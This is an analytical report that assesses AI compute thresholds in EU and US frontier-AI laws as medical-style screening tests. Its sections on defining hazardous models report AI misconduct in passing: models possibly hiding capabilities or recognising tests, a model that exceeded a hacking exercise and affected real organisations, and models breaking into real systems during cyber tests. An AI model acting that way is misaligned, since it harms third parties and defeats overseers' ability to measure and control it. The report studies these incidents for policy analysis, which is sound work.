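# Regulatory thresholds for frontier AI judged as screening tests

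## Screening tests and the AI thresholds now in law

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write large programs, explain laboratory chemistry or work through a long task on a computer without help. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws to reduce the chance that such a model causes a catastrophe. Legislators first had to decide which models and companies the rules should cover. Nobody has the staff or methods to examine every AI model in the world for danger, so they chose signs that are easy to measure. The main one is the amount of computation used to train the model, and the American laws add the developer's annual revenue. The rules apply to models or companies above a stated number, called the threshold or cut-off, and mostly don't apply to those below it.

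Doctors have used rules like this for decades and call them screening tests. A screening test is a quick, inexpensive check that a health service offers to a large number of people, most of them well, to find the few who need a closer look. For example, the stool test for bowel cancer, which people can do at home, detects traces of blood. Piles and harmless polyps also bleed, so people who test positive need a colonoscopy to get a diagnosis. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks at the bowel wall through a camera and can take a piece of tissue for the laboratory.

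A diagnosis needs to be right because surgeons operate on the strength of it. A positive screening result only leads to a second, more expensive test, so screening programmes tolerate many mistakes. Some healthy people are alarmed by a positive result and spend a morning at the hospital and, more seriously, some ill people are told they are well. To judge a screening test, we need to know how often it makes each kind of mistake, and medicine has a standard way of counting them.

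Training computation corresponds to the blood traces. It does no harm itself, but legislators care about it because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do damage in more ways. A recital in the EU's AI Act (one of the explanatory passages before the articles) describes the total computation used in training as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do, in the text reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The act also calls for thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities, in the wording reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Whether the thresholds are strong predictors is an empirical question, and the vocabulary of screening is a good way to frame it.

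### Counting the errors

The example cohort is an invented population of 1,000 AI models. Twenty are hazardous, meaning that they could cause or materially enable catastrophic harm, and the other 980 are harmless. An examination thorough enough to serve as the reference standard, the best available way to establish the truth, has shown which are which. A strict cut-off, set high enough that only a small part of the cohort exceeds it, flags 16 of the 20 hazardous models and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

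| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of hazardous models that the threshold flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless models that it does not flag, here 931 out of 980, or 95%. Each measure uses only one of the two columns, so in principle neither depends on how common hazardous models are.

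The rows give the figures a regulator with a list of flagged models would want. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are hazardous, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged models that are harmless, here 931 out of 935, or 99.6%. Both depend heavily on prevalence, the share of all models that are hazardous, which in this cohort is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

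Someone who saw only the sensitivity and the specificity would call this a rather good test. It finds four hazardous models in five and clears nineteen harmless ones in twenty. And yet three alarms out of four are false! The reason is that harmless models outnumber hazardous ones 49 to 1, and 5% of a big group comes to more than 80% of a tiny one. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

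For the example cohort, the numerator is 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016. The denominator adds the false alarms, 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, for a total of 0.065. Dividing 0.016 by 0.065 gives 0.246, or about 25%, as before.

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common hazardous models are. If 200 of the 1,000 models were hazardous, the same cut-off would flag 160 of them and 40 harmless ones, so four out of five alarms would be genuine. If only 2 were hazardous, it would flag fewer than two on average, along with about 50 harmless models, for a positive predictive value of 3%. A threshold that works well among a handful of leading models can therefore produce mostly false alarms when a regulator applies it to every model anyone trains.

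When the condition is rare, better sensitivity does little to reduce the share of positive results that are false alarms. Suppose an improved test caught all 20 hazardous models in the example cohort and still flagged 49 harmless ones. The positive predictive value would rise from 25% to 29%. Halving the false positive rate instead, with sensitivity still at 80%, would raise it to about 40%.

A value of 25% is acceptable for a first screening. A regulator who picked a model at random would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding a hazardous one, but picking from the 65 flagged models raises the chance to about 1 in 4. A team of evaluators could conceivably examine all 65. However, if the flag alone triggers expensive obligations and nobody examines the flagged models more closely, the developers of 49 harmless models must pay to meet those obligations for as long as the rule stands.

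The negative predictive value, by contrast, is high for almost any rule, because only 2% of the models in this cohort are hazardous. A threshold so high that it flagged nothing would miss every hazardous model, yet it would have a negative predictive value of 98% and classify 98% of the models correctly, against 94.7% for the strict cut-off. Showing that nearly all the models below a threshold are harmless is therefore very weak evidence that the threshold works. The share of hazardous models missed is more informative, and the strict cut-off missed 4 of 20.

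All these figures are invented. No official study has measured the sensitivity or specificity of any AI threshold now in law, and the prevalence of hazardous models is unknown.

### What a compute threshold counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in its output and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. By that rule, a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that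 sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to do this, and 30,000 such chips would need about three months. FLOP measures total work, while operations *per second* measure speed, and people often confuse the two. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, describes the legal thresholds as operations per second.

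The American laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The total covers the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) and other material changes the developer makes.

This number is attractive largely because it is convenient. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so California's law covers a company that has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the line. The legislature also told the state's Department of Technology what to consider when it recommends changes to the definitions. The considerations listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI legislation, include whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and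 whether outsiders can verify it. These are good qualities in a screening sign, but a number can have all of them and still predict danger poorly.

### The laws and their numbers

The 10^26 threshold came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model to cross the threshold.

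State legislators kept the number in the California act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also includes it.

| Rule | Status | Training compute above | Test of company size |
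|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Law since 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | None in the compute rule |
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Most duties only above $500 million in revenue in the preceding year |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, main duties 2028 | 10^26 operations | Same as California |
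| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | 10^26 operations | Matches California's definition |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | 10^26 operations | *Large*: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. *Very large*: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the threshold in the EU but below it in California, New York and Illinois. The thresholds also play different legal roles. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which follows the act as it stood on 27 July 2026, the stricter European rules apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that includes models with high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to have such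 capabilities, but developers can contest that presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category. The American laws define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities.

The duties that follow from a flag depend on the developer's revenue. In California, a developer with a frontier model and modest revenue must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in public, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.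 The American laws therefore use compute to classify models and revenue to classify the companies that develop them. Legislators added the revenue test largely to spare smaller firms.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act identified large developers by computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue line. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the original act also included a floor of $100 million in computing cost and covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model to get much of its ability at a fraction of the price. The amendment removed both provisions, which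 also affects who gets flagged. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, so some models are outside the population being screened.

Illinois copied the thresholds and attached more requirements to them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. From January 2028, they must have a published risk framework and a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial stake in the company. Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts are discussing similar bills, according to CSIS.

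Federal thresholds are less settled. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework but replaced the single revenue threshold for companies with two tiers. To fall into either tier, a developer must meet both a revenue figure and a spending figure. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed outside body to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

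The bill would displace state rules on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the kind of statute the bill's preemption clause targets. That displacement is still some way off. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

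These texts also differ in who may move the cut-off. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only send the legislature a yearly recommendation, with the first due by 1 January 2027. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 federal bill that relied on compute alone, again at 10^26 operations, would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to a new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but never lower them. Raising a cut-off can reduce false positives, but it cannot reduce false negatives and may add some.

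California's legislators acknowledged that their threshold might eventually miss dangerous models. In the findings that open SB 53, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need another law. They also wrote there that they had set the threshold high to avoid burdening smaller companies.

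The FRONTIER Act came closest to writing the two error rates into a statute. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level best suited to "encompass" the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to "not encompass those whose activities do not". The first requirement is sensitivity and the second is specificity. To apply them, an official would need a way to tell which models present catastrophic risk. The compute figure can't supply that, because it is the test being evaluated.

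## What counts as a hazardous model

The models in the example cohort were already labeled hazardous or harmless. Real regulators would need a definition of "hazardous" and a reference standard for applying it before they could measure a compute threshold's sensitivity.

Measures that track harm more closely are harder to take. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. A model's capabilities are a better proxy but take more work to establish. Risk itself, the likelihood and severity of harm, would be the ideal measure, but they consider estimates of it "still highly unreliable". American aviation rules can limit failures that rule out a safe landing to one per billion flight hours because the industry has decades of flights and crashes to reason from, whereas AI has no comparable record.

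### Dangerous in itself, or dangerous for its time

Under an absolute definition, a model is hazardous if it has a specified capability to do harm. California's SB 53 comes close to this, defining catastrophic risk as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One route it lists is expert-level help with a biological weapon. Under such a definition, a model that could give that help in 2026 will still be hazardous in 2036, unless the world has become better at stopping the attack.

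The EU's definition is relative. Article 3 of the AI Act says that a model has "high-impact capabilities" when it matches or exceeds what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. Koessler and colleagues noticed the same feature in a British government definition of frontier AI, which once referred to "today's most advanced models" and later dropped the word "today's". The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and a model can stop qualifying without changing. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier systems, and none of these would qualify now.

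One decent argument for the relative definition is that new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, so a regulator who watches the frontier doesn't have to list every danger beforehand. But a model a year behind the frontier may be able to help somebody make a pathogen, and it would not count as hazardous under a relative definition. The relative definition also makes compute thresholds look more accurate than they may be. Capability tends to rise with compute, so a rule that covers the biggest training runs will mostly cover the most capable models, whether or not size or capability has much to do with catastrophe. The two definitions of a hazardous model diverge further as time passes and training gets cheaper.

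Definitions also differ in how many kinds of harm they include. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object to the usual concentration on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Their definition of intolerable risk also includes inequality, economic loss and severe harm to human rights, including damage that builds up slowly through discrimination or misinformation. Under that definition, many more models would count as hazardous, including small, specialised tools that no compute threshold would flag. A threshold could therefore have high sensitivity for biological weapons but very low sensitivity for discrimination. This report covers only catastrophic harm, because the thresholds in the American laws target it.

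### Four ways to find out

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a model the kind of task an attacker would face, such as finding a flaw in software or fixing a failed virology protocol, and scores the answers. It is the nearest thing AI has to a laboratory test, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. It is less informative when a model is too capable for the tasks. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, reported testing Claude Mythos 5, then one of the most capable models from the AI company Anthropic, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.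 It based that judgement on past trends and a little information from Anthropic as well as on the test.

An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability more convincingly than it can show that a model lacks one. Models may also hide what they can do, a problem doctors don't have with a colonoscopy because polyps don't respond to being examined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

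A developer judging whether its own model has crossed a risk threshold draws on much more evidence: internal tests, records of use and the opinions of the people who built it. Anthropic uses two such thresholds in biology and chemistry, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A model between the two thresholds counts as hazardous only under the lower one, so a regulator relying on the developer's finding would still have to choose which threshold to use.

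Deciding which models count as hazardous also means deciding how to classify uncertain cases. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic said that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could not give the same assurance about its current models, for which "the evidence is no longer certain", according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, and it added stronger safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't settle whether to score these models as hazardous or non-hazardous. The measured sensitivity of any threshold will depend on how the scorer classifies models that their developers can't clear.

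The developer can also change the thresholds. According to its contents list, the August report updated those for novel weapons and for automating AI research. Outside reviews matter here because the developer has an obvious interest in whether its model counts as hazardous.

Two METR reviews of that report came out in the autumn. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's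 methods would detect a higher risk. In screening terms, the result was negative, but the reviewers doubted the test's sensitivity.

For the first review, the reviewers had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the second, METR had a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The reviewers could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it, even with far better access than any regulator is likely to have for hundreds of models.

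A controlled trial measures what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them no protocols and did not tell them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

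The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The trial was too small to establish whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The planners chose this sample size because they had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

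Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models did poorly at DNA assembly, where they often produced wrong sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

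Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They studied novices, and an expert would know which of a model's answers to ignore. They also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones had overtaken by the time the study was published in February 2026. A trial that needs eight weeks, a laboratory and 150 volunteers for one generation of models can't serve as the reference standard for a population of them, but it can show how inaccurate the easier standards are. The models in this trial were chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks, and those scores did not carry over to laboratory work.

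Claude Opus 4 is one model on which the standards disagree sharply. It belonged to the generation that did well on the benchmarks. Anthropic gave it safeguards aimed mostly at content that might help novices recreate known biological weapons, so in practice the company treated that danger as a real possibility. But novices who could use it and its rivals without classifiers were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices without access. Anthropic later said the model was nowhere near dangerous in the hands of sophisticated users. An evaluator could reasonably classify Opus 4 as either hazardous or not hazardous.

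Trials of later models may suggest the opposite. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributing the company's strong biological safeguards to "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Uplift is the extra success that people get from using the model. Amodei does not say in that statement which models or users the trials involved, so their results can't be compared with those of the published trial. They still suggest that a verdict from mid-2025 soon became outdated.

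Actual incidents seem to be the hardest standard to dispute, but it can't be limited to completed catastrophes. In a population where none has happened, no model would count as hazardous, and sensitivity would be zero divided by zero. Lesser incidents are more common. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Those actions prove a capability, and perhaps a disposition, more firmly than any questionnaire could have. OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, is evidence of the same kind.

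Incidents involve models that people have used carelessly or maliciously, so they are poor evidence about the rest. Ortutay reports that, apart from one campaign to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases Anthropic described in September involved its newest and most powerful models. Someone scoring models by those cases would have marked the older, weaker ones as hazardous. Waiting for incidents also defeats the purpose of screening, which is to find hazardous models before they cause harm.

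The capability evaluation is the only one of the four that is quick enough to run on hundreds of models, so any attempt to score the legal thresholds will probably rely on it. Researchers could then check the evaluations against the trials and incidents, as pathologists check scans against tissue. This requires evaluations with agreed pass marks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready. She writes that, for loss of control, there are no settled methods of measurement and companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

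### Model, system or company

The Mythos 5 incident further complicates the definition, because the institute had deliberately connected the exercise to the internet and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. A released model may have much the same weights, but its users have to work through those safeguards. A hazardous model, which has the capability to do serious harm, is therefore different from a hazardous deployment, which makes that capability available to someone or leaves the model free to use it.

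The same model can be riskier in one deployment than in another. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover conversations by Anthropic's contractors for the next eleven months. During that time, the same models ran both with and without the filters. A compute figure can't distinguish between the two deployments, because training ended before either began.

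This makes a model's capability without safeguards the fairer standard to score a compute threshold against. It is also the more cautious one, because safeguards fail, thieves can steal weights, and anyone who downloads an openly published model can remove its protections. The drawback is that a powerful model counts as hazardous forever, even if its developer guards it well. Counting only released models would also be risky. Anthropic's August report treats catastrophe from misaligned models as more likely to come through the company's internal use than through outside customers, and The Next Web notes that the report disclosed an internal model with no planned release.

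The test could apply to something larger than a model, such as a system or a company. A *system* is a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards, and one model can be part of thousands of systems. Raman and colleagues consider only models because, they argue, one large model is usually central to whatever people build with it. METR (2026), in a June progress report, finds periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than testing each model at release. This approach suits risks from internal use and from security, which depend more on the company than on any one model.

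The choice of unit changes the error rates. Suppose each of the four hazardous models that the strict cut-off misses in the example cohort belongs to a company that also has a flagged hazardous model. Sensitivity is still 80% if the scorer counts models, but it is 100% if the scorer counts companies, because every company with a hazardous model has had at least one flagged. Specificity is just as easy to shift. Developers release huge numbers of slightly altered copies of small models. If a scorer added 9,000 harmless copies to the cohort, all below the cut-off, specificity would rise from 95% to 99.5%, although the regulator would still have the same 49 false alarms.

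### The misses that nobody sees

Even if evaluators had a good reference standard, they would still have to decide which models to use it on. The natural choice is the flagged models, because the laws require somebody to assess them and they look the most worrying.

In the example cohort, the evaluators examine only the 65 flagged models and find that 16 are hazardous. They miss the 4 hazardous models among the other 935. Because the threshold flagged all 16 hazardous models they know of, its apparent sensitivity is 100%, while its true sensitivity is 80% (16 of 20). If they assume the 935 are harmless, apparent specificity is 95%, and the threshold appears very accurate. Apparent sensitivity would still be 100% if the threshold had flagged only 2 of the 20 hazardous models.

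Epidemiologists call this verification bias. In medicine, it arises because doctors rarely perform a colonoscopy on someone whose stool test was clear. It also means a regulator can't tell from its own files what it has missed. The bias doesn't affect the positive predictive value, 16 out of 65, because that figure uses only flagged models.

Something very similar happened at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs in which the model also had internet access. The search appeared to have caught everything until August, when staff preparing material for METR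 came across those transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much better evidence than before, because the search covered so many transcripts and found the known cases again. Still, Claude did not review the other 472 million or so, and the result depends on the first scan having missed nothing important among them.

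Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. It needs a reference result for at least some of the people who tested negative. The analyst works out how common the disease is in that sample and scales it up to everyone with a negative test. Say evaluators examine a random 234 of the 935 unflagged models and find one that is hazardous. Then:

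estimated misses = 935 × (1 ÷ 234) ≈ 4

corrected sensitivity = 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 80%

Without the scaling, the estimate would be 16 flagged models out of 17 known hazardous ones, or 94%. The corrected figure is right on average but imprecise, because it depends on a single hazardous model found in the sample. A random sample of that size would contain none of the four unflagged hazardous models almost a third of the time, and the estimate would return to 100%. If the sample contained two, the estimate would drop to 67%.

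The method assumes that, among models with the same test result, evaluators choose which to examine independently of whether they are hazardous. Random sampling guarantees this, and analysts can relax the assumption if they have recorded the other reasons for the choice. Evaluators who pick unflagged models because of a rumour or an alarming benchmark score will overestimate how many are hazardous, while those who rely on developers to volunteer may underestimate it. For AI models, even the method's first input is missing, because there is no complete list of models below the thresholds and so nobody knows what number should replace 935.

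The other correction deals with a reference standard that makes mistakes of its own. Suppose evaluators examine all 1,000 models with an evaluation that recognises 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly condemns 5% of the harmless ones. It will label 18 hazardous models correctly and 49 harmless ones incorrectly, 67 in all, more than three times the true number. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to work back from such a count in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*:

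true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 ÷ 0.85, which gives the correct 2%. The formula uses the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity, so the accuracy of the result depends on theirs. An analyst who believed the specificity was 93% instead of 95% would get a prevalence below zero.

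The same evaluation would badly distort the apparent sensitivity of the compute threshold, whose true sensitivity is 80%. If the evaluation's errors were unrelated to compute, the threshold would have flagged only about 17 of the 67 models labelled hazardous, giving an apparent sensitivity of 25%. But an evaluation that measures general capability rather than danger will tend to mislabel the same large, capable models that the threshold flags. If both tests wrongly flagged exactly the same 49 models, apparent sensitivity would be about 95%. Correcting for prevalence isn't enough to fix this, because the analyst must also know how strongly the two tests' errors are correlated.

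To estimate any of these quantities for AI, researchers would need to try the evaluations on a set of models already known to be hazardous or not, including some below the thresholds. Medical researchers build such sets from biopsies and years of follow-up. But an AI model can be out of date before anyone has followed it for a year, and METR's reviewers could not determine whether the models they examined were hazardous, even with privileged access to a single company.

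## Training compute as a screening test

Nobody can score a compute threshold directly without a set of models known to be hazardous or harmless. But we can still ask whether compute should work as a screening sign, and people debated that at length in 2024, soon after the first thresholds appeared. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the fullest defence. It calls compute "only a very crude proxy" for risk and argues that regulators should use it as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself, the equivalent of a medical diagnosis, should then decide which precautions its developer must take.

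### The case for compute, and the objections

The most important premise behind compute thresholds is that training compute tracks danger, which depends on three linked claims. First, researchers have found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Second, models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. Third, more capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more things and rely on them more.

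Heim and Koessler admit that every step from training compute to risk is only loosely connected to the next. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks performance improved again with even larger models. An ability can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually. Risk also depends on much besides capability, such as how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

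Each imperfect link between compute and risk weakens the correlation between them. Suppose each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which is high by the standards of social science. In the simplest case, where each quantity affects only the next, compute would correlate with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how compute can predict loss well and catastrophe rather poorly.

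Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, challenged this premise in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities emerge at which scale, and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, since a crude indicator can be good enough for a first filter. This is a decent answer to the complaint that compute is crude, but a weaker one to the complaint that the relationship keeps changing, because someone has to keep resetting a test that gets less accurate every year. Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual.

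*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also defended the premise. It conceded that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because the most advanced language models had always been among them. The essay proposed a line between the compute used to train GPT-4 and that used for its successor. Developers would test every model above the line, and regulators would raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous.

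The second premise is that compute is countable. A developer can easily calculate it as a single number, whereas the quality of training data has many dimensions and benchmarks go out of date. The only serious dispute about counting is which operations to include.

Compute is also known early. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total before they start. That lets a regulator require good security before there are any model weights to steal. The weak point is computation used after pretraining, the main training run. Much of the ability of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, came from reinforcement learning and from the computation it used while answering. *Transformer*'s essay suggests counting those operations too. The threshold would then cover them, but less of the total would be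 known early, because developers can keep adding reinforcement learning, and users can keep adding computation, long after the planned run has finished.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. These are close to the abilities that worry legislators. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, so the best-established link in Heim and Koessler's chain covers only pretraining.

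The fourth premise is that outsiders can check the figure. Companies that rent out computing power know how many chips a customer used and for how long, so they can confirm a total without seeing the model or its data. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined OpenAI, questioned this premise in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He noted that Google DeepMind had published a method that pointed towards training one model across several sites, and that universities might one day pool their computers in the same way. *Transformer*'s essay answers that no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for runs at that price, but Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of 10^26 operations at only about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price per chip and excluding staff and experiments. The essay's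 argument is weaker for dangerous models that cost less to train.

Finally, Heim and Koessler argue that developers would have to sacrifice capability to evade the threshold. With a given set of methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model, and presumably a less dangerous one. By contrast, a developer could lower a benchmark score on purpose without making the model much worse.

Ball's main objection to compute thresholds, and the best one in the debate, is that companies try to cut compute costs whether or not there is a law. He compares the thresholds with American banking rules, which get stricter as a bank grows. Banks accept those rules because they want to grow anyway. AI developers already want to spend less on each unit of capability, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball also points to model merging, which combines existing models with very little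 new training. The Japanese company Sakana AI had merged openly available models into one that beat both originals on benchmarks.

Heim and Koessler's answer is that better methods are ordinary progress and not evasion. That is a fair point about developers' honesty, but it doesn't improve the screening test, because a hazardous model below the threshold is a false negative whether its developer was trying to avoid the law or only to save money.

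Ball concluded that if regulators raised the compute threshold along with the frontier, it would cover only the biggest companies, which already test their models, and miss smaller ones that reached the same capability with less compute. If they left it unchanged, much of the industry would eventually exceed it. The first option reduces sensitivity and the second reduces specificity. He favored dropping compute as a trigger for regulating models, but was willing to keep reporting requirements for the very largest training runs.

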